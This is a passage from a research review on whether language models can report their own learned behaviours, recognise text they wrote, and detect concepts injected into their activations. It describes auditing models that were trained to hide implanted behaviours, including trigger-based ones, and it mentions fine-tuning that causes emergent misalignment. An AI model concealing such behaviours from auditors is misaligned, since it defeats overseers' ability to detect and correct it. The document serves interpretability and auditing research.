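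Models may also improve at reporting with practice. When Plunkett and colleagues gave their models the correct weights for half of the imaginary agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so its reports partly described how it had behaved before the training.

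Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained a single LoRA adapter to make each copy state its own behaviour. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy instead of retraining it. Without the adapter, Qwen models described their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With it, the rate increased with model size, from 37.7% for the smallest to 77.3% for the largest. With an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained not to admit their hidden behaviour, gave at least one correct description of it.

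The adapter is much less reliable outside its own training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue and on another that answers entirely in French after a trigger. It gave at least one correct report for every question about the first model. It gave no correct reports about the second, and at least 99% of its answers confidently described a behaviour that model didn't have.

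Their alternative is a separate adapter for each model. It uses the model's activations on its fine-tuning data to find a direction for the learned behaviour, and keeps that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Across seven hidden behaviours and a control model with none, 29% of answers with this adapter described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the general adapter. The new adapter also seems to report what the model has learned, not just what was in the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it on early versions of the French-answering model, which had trained on the data but barely acquired the behaviour. At most 8% of their questions revealed the behaviour in those versions, compared with more than 50% once the model had mostly acquired it. As with SALVE, though, the tool does part of the detecting, because it finds the relevant direction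 from the data and activations before anyone asks the model a question.

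## Whether models recognise text they wrote

Every model's writing contains evidence of which model wrote it, and some of this evidence affects how models process text. G. and Lindsey told several models to play a pirate and found that each one still made more confident predictions after its own text than after another model's. Self-recognition tests measure whether a model can also say which text is its own. Since 2024, accuracy on these tests has ranged from chance to 95%. The results vary so much partly because researchers ask the question in different ways, and partly because models tend to claim they wrote whichever text they think is best.

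### Three early tests

In April 2024, GPT-4 seemed to recognise its own writing fairly well. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those of the two stronger models. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the experimenters averaged each model's confidence over both orders.

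That summer, Rudolf Laine and colleagues set a different task, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AwarenessBench*. A model is given the first 128 characters of a passage and continues it. Later, it sees its continuation beside the human original and has to pick out its own. In a second version, the model sees one such pair, labelled as the work of two unnamed writers, and has to match a new pair to the same writers. Results varied between models, but some were clearly above chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

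A model can pass either version without knowing its own style. It can pass the first by telling machine writing from human writing, and the second by matching one text to another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that today's strongest models can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a single text, but that identifying which model wrote it is much harder because models now write so similarly. A test of self-recognition therefore needs text from other models as well as from people.

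*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognise their own answers, using a method inspired by banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions meant to reveal which model was answering, such as a request to invent an entity and give it three powers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, and asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

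When asked to pick out its own answer, Claude 3 Opus chose it over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models generally favoured the same models' answers, in an order that resembled public rankings of ability. Their choices hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues instead asked which answer was better. The researchers concluded that the models were picking the answer they rated best. They suggested that training may be responsible, because developers reward models for producing answers that people prefer, and those preferences are similar from one developer to the next.

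Some models also had habits that made their answers identifiable. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, while Claude 3 Opus often began by saying that, as an AI, it could not really answer. When answers were limited to about 100 words, Claude recognised 82% of its answers that had such an introductory remark and 62% of those with neither a remark nor a refusal. It may therefore be able to recognise some of its answers without these obvious signs. The models did no better on questions they had written, which suggests they could not predict what would distinguish their own answers.

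A preference for the best text would explain much of what Panickssery and colleagues found, since GPT-4 was the strongest of their three models and Llama 2 failed to pick out its own text only when compared with stronger models. It doesn't explain a 2023 experiment they cite by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, in which GPT-4 picked out its own short fable less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5.

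### Text credited to famous models

Models almost entirely failed to recognise their own text when they had more candidates to choose from. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then tried to identify which of the ten had written each text.

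When the ten models guessed which of them had written a text, their accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both short and long texts, and random guessing would give 10%. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

When asked "Who are you?", nine of the models always gave the right family name, while GLM-4.5 said it was Claude half the time. But in their written reasoning, four models often linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as an invented option, reasoning that no such model had been released. It also attributed a Gemini text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

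A model can therefore fail this test even if it recognises its own style, because it also has to connect that style with a name. GPT-5, for example, was unlikely to choose a name it thought was fake. Asking "Did you write this?" removes the need to choose a name but creates another problem.

### Models that always say yes or no

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written each text. Since only one text in ten was its own, a model that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, which the researchers count as failure.

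But a model could score below 90% and still recognise its own writing. Suppose it says "yes" to half of its own texts and to a fifth of everyone else's. It clearly distinguishes the two, yet its accuracy is only

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

The F1 score is a better measure here, because it is high only if a model says "yes" to most of its own texts and few of the others. The imaginary model would score 0.30, and one that always said "yes" would score 0.18. All ten real models scored below 0.30, so any recognition they had was weak.

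Models differed most in how readily they answered "yes" when asked whether they had written a text. One model's accuracy on long texts was only 11.4%. This must have been Gemini, the only model that mostly answered "yes" to them. GPT-5, Grok 4 and two others almost never answered "yes". In one case, GPT-5's reasoning was that claiming authorship without being certain was a bad idea. Bai and colleagues add that developers may have trained commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid giving an impression of self-consciousness.

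A tendency to accept or reject nearly everything is called attribution bias. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, correct for it by giving a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, however many there are of each:

score = ½ × (share of own texts accepted) + ½ × (share of other texts rejected).

A model that always outputs "no" scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. A model that always outputs "yes" or answers at random also scores 0.5. The imaginary model above scores 0.65.

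This correction removes the undeserved credit, but it can't reveal knowledge that the bias hides. If a model says "no" to 99% of texts, its score will be close to 0.5 even if it is slightly less confident about saying "no" to its own. Panickssery and colleagues had found this pattern in GPT-4, which was very unlikely to say "yes" to any single summary but gave a somewhat higher probability of "yes" to its own. They divided the probability of "yes" for the model's own summary by the sum of that probability and the one for a rival summary. A model that gives "yes" a 2% probability for its own text and 1% for another's would score 0.67 on this measure, although it would answer "no" to both.

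Smaller models can do worse than guessing at recognising their own text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, although their activations separated their own texts from others.

### One study with four formats

St. Amand and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had disagreed. They collected answers from 21 models to 250 prompts in four domains: summaries of how-to articles, everyday chatbot requests, questions that raise safety concerns, and programming tasks. Each model then judged its own answers and those of the other models. The researchers showed it either one answer or a pair, placed in the user's message or in the model's own turn.

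When answers appear in the user's message, the experimenters tell the model that it wrote one of them in another conversation. The other arrangement shows the model a conversation in which the user asks the same question twice and the model appears to give two different answers. A final message says that one of these has been replaced. The experimenters have actually inserted both, taking the model's own answer from an earlier recording. In both arrangements, the model cannot remember writing the text in the current conversation.

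When the user's message contained a pair of texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% in several domains. On single texts, most models scored close to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth. GPT-4.1, which had not stood out on pairs, did well on single texts in all four domains. A researcher who tested one model in one format could easily have reached either of the earlier conclusions.

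Some of the drop in accuracy from pairs to single texts would occur even if the model distinguished its own writing equally well in both tasks. Suppose a model has an internal score for how much a text resembles its own writing, and the scores of its own and other texts form bell curves *d* standard deviations apart, as in the calculation for PHLE. Given a pair, the model only has to pick the text with the higher score, so its accuracy is the AUC, Φ(*d*/√2). Given a single text, it has to compare the score with a fixed cutoff, and the best cutoff gives an accuracy of only Φ(*d*/2). GPT-4's 73.5% on pairs would therefore become 67% on single texts, even if it had no bias towards "yes" or "no".

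### Choosing the better text

To test whether models claim the text they think best, St. Amand and colleagues needed a measure of how good each writer was. They used Elo ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A lead of 100 points means that a model wins about 64% of such votes. For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the rating of the other writer from the rating of the model doing the judging, then fitted the line

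accuracy = β × (difference in rating) + α,

with the same slope β for every model and a separate α for each model in each domain. The α is the accuracy that the line predicts against a writer with the same rating.

The table's 23 cases with text in the user's message come from 20 models, three of which the researchers tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The tests that put text in the model's own turn covered only 12 models. The last column counts cases whose 95% interval lies entirely above 0.5.

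| Format | Change in accuracy per 100 Elo points | Average accuracy at equal rating | Above 0.5 at equal rating | Clearly above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.60 | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Single text, in the user's message | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pair, in the model's own turns | 0.09 | 0.60 | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single text, in the model's own turn | 0.05 | 0.52 | 8 of 12 | 8 |

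On the fitted line for pairs shown in the user's message, an average model identifies its own text 60% of the time when the other writer has the same rating, 75% when the other writer is rated 100 points lower, and 45% when the other writer is rated 100 points higher. The difference in rating explains 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R²) within each model and domain, depending on the format.

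The results below 50% are the most informative, because a model that simply had trouble recognising its own style would score about 50% against a strong writer. To score lower, it must be favouring the other text for some reason, most likely because it is better written.

The slopes for single texts look much flatter than those for pairs, partly because of the correction for attribution bias. Half of the corrected score comes from the model's own texts and is the same whichever rival the model faces, so only the other half can change with the rival's rating. Doubling the slopes for single texts to allow for this gives 0.12 and 0.10, close to the slopes for pairs.

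In a second experiment, St. Amand and colleagues compared recognition with the models' judgements of quality. They repeated the user-message tests with almost the same wording, but asked which of two answers was better, or whether a single answer met the model's standards. For pairs, the models that most often picked their own answer as the better one were also the best at recognising it, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. For single texts, R² was lower, from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because most scores were close to 0.5.

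This correlation could arise because a model claims texts it rates highly, or because it gives higher ratings to texts it recognises as its own. Panickssery and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The Elo result is better evidence that quality influences claims of authorship, because the ratings come from people's votes and can't depend on whether a model recognises its own writing.

### Accuracy against equally rated writers

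A model that only chose the better text would score 0.5 against writers with the same rating. Most models scored higher. For pairs in the user's message, the fitted accuracy at equal rating was 0.78 for Qwen 3.0 80B, 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.1. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was clearly below 0.5. Accuracy was much lower on single texts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 0.62, while Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fell to 0.51.

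The bell-curve calculation explains only part of this fall. An average of 0.60 on pairs should become about 0.57 on single texts, but the observed averages were 0.54 for texts in the user's message and 0.52 for texts in the model's own turn. Attribution bias probably explains some of the rest, since a model that is biased towards "yes" or "no" uses a bad cutoff.

The 0.52 is also surprising because, in that format, the text follows a system message and a question, just as it did when the model first wrote it. If the wording is the same, the network should compute the same activations for the model's own answer as it did then, apart from rounding. Yet models did worst in this format, so recreating the original activations is not enough to make a model recognise its answer when asked.

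Accuracy above 0.5 against a model with the same Elo rating might not prove that a model recognises its own text, because Elo measures human preferences rather than the model's. Training shapes both how a model writes and which writing it prefers, so a model could prefer its own answer to one that people rate equally highly. If it picked the answer it preferred, it would identify its own text correctly without recognising it. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to use pairs that the model itself rates as equally good. Elo is also an overall rating, so two models with the same rating can differ a great deal at programming.

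St. Amand and colleagues also looked separately at pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. Across all pairs, higher-rated models were better at recognition, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80. Among the closely matched pairs, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Some models, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did better than chance, but few comparisons were left, and many were between models from the same developer. This result also gives little reason to expect that greater strength alone makes a model better at recognising itself.

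Models could also use length as a clue. In earlier work by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, Llama 3 8B became worse at recognising its own text when all the answers had similar lengths. St. Amand and colleagues controlled for neither length nor correctness. Their 95% intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they don't account for different models judging the same writers' texts. The evidence still favours some real recognition in a few models, since a score of 0.78 against equals is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show what those models are recognising.

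### Training models to recognise text

Models can quickly learn to recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, after which both models picked out their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Training on one newspaper dataset also improved their performance on another.

St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to recognise their own answers to everyday requests in one format, then tested how well this ability transferred to the others. The table gives the average change in accuracy in those other formats.

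| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in the user's message | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.56 |
| Single text, in the user's message | +0.13 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Pair, in the model's own turns | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| Single text, in the model's own turn | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.13 |

The skill transferred between formats, but only Qwen made large gains. It transferred less evenly between domains. When the researchers trained models on pairs from other domains and tested them on safety questions, Llama's accuracy rose by 0.54 and Qwen's fell by 0.28. Training for recognition also made all three models more likely to rate their own answers as better, which matters when developers use them as judges.

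The researchers then trained models to claim another model's writing as their own. Qwen 3.0 30B learned to do this with GPT-OSS 120B's answers to everyday requests. On safety questions, which this training did not include, the share of pairs in which it claimed the GPT-OSS answer rose by 95 percentage points, so it must have risen from at most 5% to at least 95%.

A model can learn to claim a style as its own whether or not it is. High accuracy after training is therefore no evidence of privileged access. Whether or not a model has been trained to recognise its own text, such evidence would have to come from comparing it with an equally capable model that has seen just as much of its writing.

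Training for other purposes can also destroy the ability. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models' self-recognition fell to chance after fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Training the models to recognise their own text reversed the harmful behaviour, but other training meant to restore their general abilities worked about as well.

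## Signs of authorship in a model's activations

A simple classifier that reads a model's activations can distinguish that model's text from human writing almost without error, although models often do little better than chance when asked which text they wrote. The gap between these results is smaller than it looks, because most such classifiers detect machine writing in general and do much worse at distinguishing one model's text from another's.

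### Averaging one layer over a text

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and compared the results with the BBC's own summaries. This is a hard test of style, because the article determines most of what a short summary can contain. To classify a summary, they run it through the model and record the activations A_l(x_i) at each token x_i in one layer *l*, usually near the middle of the network. They then average over the *n* tokens:

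r = (1/n) Σ_i A_l(x_i).

For Llama 3.1 8B, r is a list of 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

They compared this classifier with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of *T* tokens:

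PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)).

If a model assigns higher probability per token to its own summaries than to human ones, low perplexity will identify the ones it wrote. The table gives the AUCs for perplexity computed with and without the original prompt, which contained the article.

| Model | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Classifier, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
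|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.0000 | 0.9971 | 0.9999 | 0.3233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9999 | 0.9919 | 0.9916 | 0.4786 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.9996 | 0.9943 | 0.9903 | 0.4749 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9982 | 0.9707 | 0.9858 | 0.5227 |

Without the prompt, perplexity becomes useless for the Llama models, while the classifier's performance hardly changes. This is probably because perplexity combines how surprising the content is with how surprising the wording is. Suppose an article reports a warehouse fire in Leeds. With the article in the prompt, a model assigns high probability to "Leeds" and "fire" in any summary, so the remaining differences in perplexity come from the wording. The model's own wording is probable because the model sampled it from its own probabilities. Without the article, "Leeds" is surprising whoever wrote the summary. Some stories are also far more surprising than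 others, and these differences hide the small difference in style.

The classifier can avoid this problem because it uses 4,096 numbers, and training can give little weight to those that vary with the topic. A classifier trained on one category of BBC news, such as business, also worked on the others, with AUCs above 0.99. When Ardoin and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

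The chat format may matter too. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models make confident predictions only on their own text in the assistant's turn, and a summary presented alone is not in that turn. Ministral's score of 0.3233 means that it usually predicted the human summaries better than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that its training data included some of the BBC text.

### Detecting a machine or detecting itself

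One test by Ardoin and colleagues suggests that the ability they call self-recognition can be detection of machine writing in general. A classifier trained to separate Llama 3.1 8B's summaries from human ones was 98.0% accurate with Llama's summaries and 98.7% accurate with those of Ministral, another company's model. The classifier built on Ministral was more selective, with its accuracy falling from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to 81% on Llama's.

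Other researchers have used the same kind of signal to detect machine text from any source. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B as it read text by GPT-4, Cohere, Mistral and Llama models. Probes trained on one model's text and tested on another's had average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99, and 10 to 100 labelled texts were enough for near-best performance. Quaremba and colleagues conclude that the network represents a shared direction of "machineness", though they don't claim it is universal.

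The activation pattern that marks machine writing probably isn't the same for every kind of text, and a pattern that marks it in news articles can mark human writing in chat. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to separate human from machine-written German newspaper text and tested them on short chat messages. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.37, so the probes tended to rate human messages as more machine-like than the machine's. Quaremba and colleagues had mostly tested transfer within collections of similar texts, and the directions from different collections were only moderately similar.

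The signal also takes very little computation to find. On Laubrock's chats, a classifier that used only word frequencies did slightly better than the typical probe on the models' activations (an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.83). A probe's high score may therefore show only that the activations encode the words the model read.

Telling models apart is harder. Zhou and colleagues used one method for both tasks, so their results can be compared directly. They asked a model whether it had written a text and recorded its final-layer activations. For each writer, they found the 64 main directions of the activations from 400 texts, then assigned each new text to the writer whose directions better fitted its activations. The table gives the accuracy for three models with about 8 billion parameters, each separating its own answers to questions from another writer's.

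| Own text compared with text by | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.5% | 98.3% | 67.3% |
| ChatGPT | 94.3% | 95.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | – | 86.3% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | – | 60.0% |
| Llama | 65.7% | 72.5% | – |

For Qwen and DeepSeek, accuracy falls by 12 to 34 percentage points when the other writer is a small model instead of a person. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B against people is only 67.3% here, although Ardoin and colleagues separated its summaries from human ones almost perfectly. The two studies used different texts and classifiers, and a low score may only mean that the classifier was weak.

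After classifying a text, Zhou and colleagues push the model's final activations towards "yes" or "no" so strongly that the model just repeats the classification. Because of this step, they present the results as the models' own answers.

The classifier's 98% on the summaries can't be compared with the near-chance accuracy that Bai and colleagues found when they asked models to name a text's author. The classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples and chose between two authors, one of them human, while the models chose among ten candidates with no training on the task. A fair comparison would give the classifier and the model the same candidates and the same examples.

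### Signatures added by steering

Ardoin and colleagues also tested whether they could give identical copies of a model different signatures. While a copy writes, they steer it at one layer with a vector *v*:

A_l(x_i) ← A_l(x_i) + αv.

They use a strength α of 5 and choose *v* at random, then set 99.7% of its entries to zero, so it changes only about a dozen of the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector has no particular meaning, and the researchers see no obvious sign of it in the text.

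Two copies of a model, each steered with a different vector, completed the same 1,000 prompts. An unsteered copy then processed the texts, and a small neural network used that copy's activations at each token to predict which vector had steered the copy that wrote the text. Each text's label was the majority prediction across its tokens. The F1 score was 0.99 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.00 for Ministral, on both Reddit questions and openings of news articles, where chance is about 0.5. It was about 0.84 for the smallest Llama. Steering lowered the Llama models' scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2%, and Ministral's by about 6%.

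Ardoin and colleagues also read the signature without training a classifier. They compared the reader's activations with the two vectors and chose the one closer in direction. This identified the writer of 85% of Llama's texts, compared with 99% for the trained network. After another model had heavily reworded and reordered the texts, the comparison identified 78% and the trained network 89%. Text that a model writes while its activations are pushed one way therefore tends to push the activations of an identical reader the same way. This fits Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning.

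Ardoin and colleagues draw a similar parallel with subliminal learning, which works best between similar networks. Their classifiers trained on steered Llama text had F1 scores of only 0.51 to 0.65 on steered Ministral text. But Llama processed the text in both cases, and only the model that wrote it changed. There is no reason to expect a random vector to affect two unrelated networks in the same way, so the classifier was likely to fail. The test doesn't show whether Ministral's activations would reveal a signature in Llama's text, which is what matters for privileged access. The researchers also didn't ask any model whether its text carried a signature.

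### Directions that change a model's answer

These classifiers, like any probe, may find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. To test what it does use, Ackerman and Panickssery steered Llama 3 8B as it judged whether it had written a text (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, 2024). Their steering direction started as the average difference between the model's activations just before it answered about its own text and about a human one, over 290 pairs where it had judged both correctly. They then removed the parts of this direction that only made words like "yes" or "I" more likely.

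Adding the direction in layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Removing it from the activations at layer 16 cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30% but did not affect answers to unrelated questions. The model therefore uses this direction when it answers questions about authorship.

However, all three changes had much the same effect on the model's own texts and on other people's, so they changed how likely the model was to claim a text, but not how well it could tell the texts apart. Ackerman and Panickssery came closer to recognition by adding the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, which they call colouring. When the model was choosing between two texts, colouring one could make it switch its choice. But removing the direction from the texts made the model less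 confident in the right answer in only 53–58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect, so the direction normally contributes little to recognition.

The texts that aligned most strongly with the direction were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. The direction may therefore represent the kind of text that assistants in general learn to write. When length was no longer a clue, the model could still often tell its own text from human text but could hardly tell it from other models' text.

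The model also made little use of perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text. With the article in its context, it assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to the human one in 54% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But its choices had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the difference in perplexity, and in most comparisons it would have done better by picking the text with lower perplexity.

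A direction can also control the model's answer without carrying evidence from the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various summaries. The model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. G. then pushed the model's activations along a direction related to the entropy of its next-token predictions. For both kinds of summary, a strong push raised the probability to about 0.99 in one direction and lowered it to about 0.05 in the other.

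Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. Pushing only those raised the probability for human summaries from 0.16 to as much as 0.71. Pushing only the summary's own tokens either way made the model deny writing its own text. If the model simply read authorship from that direction in the summary, pushing one way should have raised the probability and pushing the other way should have lowered it. No single direction that G. measured correlated above about 0.6 with the model's answers, so the evidence is probably spread over several directions.

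### Training the answer to use the signal

In the six model families Laubrock studied, the models' answers may use little of the authorship signal that probes can read from their activations. After post-training, the models' answers about whether a person or an AI had written a text had AUCs from 0.24 to 0.68, while probes typically reached 0.83 on the chats and above 0.95 on the newspaper and textbook material. This gap resembles Amram's results for hidden traits. In 14 of 18 comparisons, the post-trained model also answered less accurately than its base model.

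To see whether training could close the gap, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and machine-written news.

| Texts judged | AUC of answers after correct labels | AUC of answers after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Chat messages | 0.34 | 0.44 |

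Probes could detect authorship about as well before this training as after it, so the training mainly changed how the model used the information. Laubrock scored the 300 chats with a probe trained on news in the original base model. The fine-tuned model's answers correlated with these scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same news predicted the answers less well, with a correlation of 0.32. The model had apparently learned to answer from a signal it already represented, and it followed that signal even on chats, where the signal pointed to the wrong writer.

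## Whether self-reports draw on internal states

Laubrock's model learned to answer from a signal in its own activations, but only after training on labelled examples. Concept injection, in which an experimenter adds a known pattern to the activations, tests whether models can detect such a signal without this training. Several models sometimes detect the pattern, but they usually miss it, and they often can't identify what it represents. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection.

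### Four criteria for an introspective report

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported the first such experiments in October 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and set four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, which means it depends causally on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a neural network is accurate, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written (internality). Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before putting it into words (metacognitive representation).

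The internality requirement excludes many reports that are true and useful. Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards the ocean, and the model writes three sentences about waves before anyone questions it. If it then says it seems preoccupied with the ocean, the report is accurate and grounded, since different steering would have produced different sentences and a different report. But the report fails internality because anyone who read the sentences could have said the same, just as anyone can count the eights in a model's list of digits.

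The last criterion is the hardest to test. If an experimenter injects a pattern for "love" into a model and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with a generic "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the injection has made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The pattern has no obvious connection with "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests some further step between the injection and the answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and does not identify the representation itself.

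### How concept injection works

To make the pattern for a word *c*, the experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about *c*" and records the activations h(*c*) at one layer, just before the reply begins. Subtracting the average for other words removes whatever all such requests have in common:

v_c = h(*c*) − mean h(*w*).

The experimenter then starts a new conversation and steers the model with this pattern at the same layer, at a chosen strength.

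Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued while the model answered. Lindsey used 50 random words for the injected thoughts, including "dust", "bread" and "constellations".

Another Claude model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The rule about order excludes detections that the model could have made by reading the concept in its own text. In one trial, the model first denied any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. It may have noticed the injection only by reading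 what it had written.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with an injected thought when the injection used the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so guessing can't explain the 20% success rate.

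The failures depended partly on the strength of the injection. Weak injections usually went unnoticed. Sometimes the model denied an injection that had plainly affected it, as when it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections dominated the answer. When "dust" was injected, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths it wrote garbled text. Some variants trained to avoid refusals also claimed injected thoughts when there were none.

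To check whether the patterns simply make the model say "yes", Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Injection did not increase "yes" answers. The model also didn't seem to claim a detection just to have a reason to talk about the concept, since the success rate was still 18% when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. But the warning about injections mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

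Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Outside researchers cannot inject patterns into Claude models because they don't have the weights. The later experiments described below used open-weight models with 4 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how detection works than of how often the strongest current models succeed. Extrapolating from Lindsey's results to stronger models would also be risky because, although Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, the more capable of the other Claude models did not consistently outperform the less capable ones.

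### A signal that fades before the answer

A model can hold evidence that a concept was injected into its activations and still answer "no" when asked about it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept while the model processed a first exchange, then removed the injection before asking about it. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model's reply could not have revealed the concept. The only evidence left when the model answered was in the keys and values it had stored from the first exchange.

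The researchers supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". With a plain description of the experiment, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how stored keys and values can carry information about earlier internal states. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

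The researchers used the logit lens to trace where the signal went when the model answered "no". This method applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64. It was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

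Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model wrongly denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it dropped in the late layers. A general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise, because injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no". Counting how often a model reports an injection can therefore seriously underestimate how much information it has about the injection.

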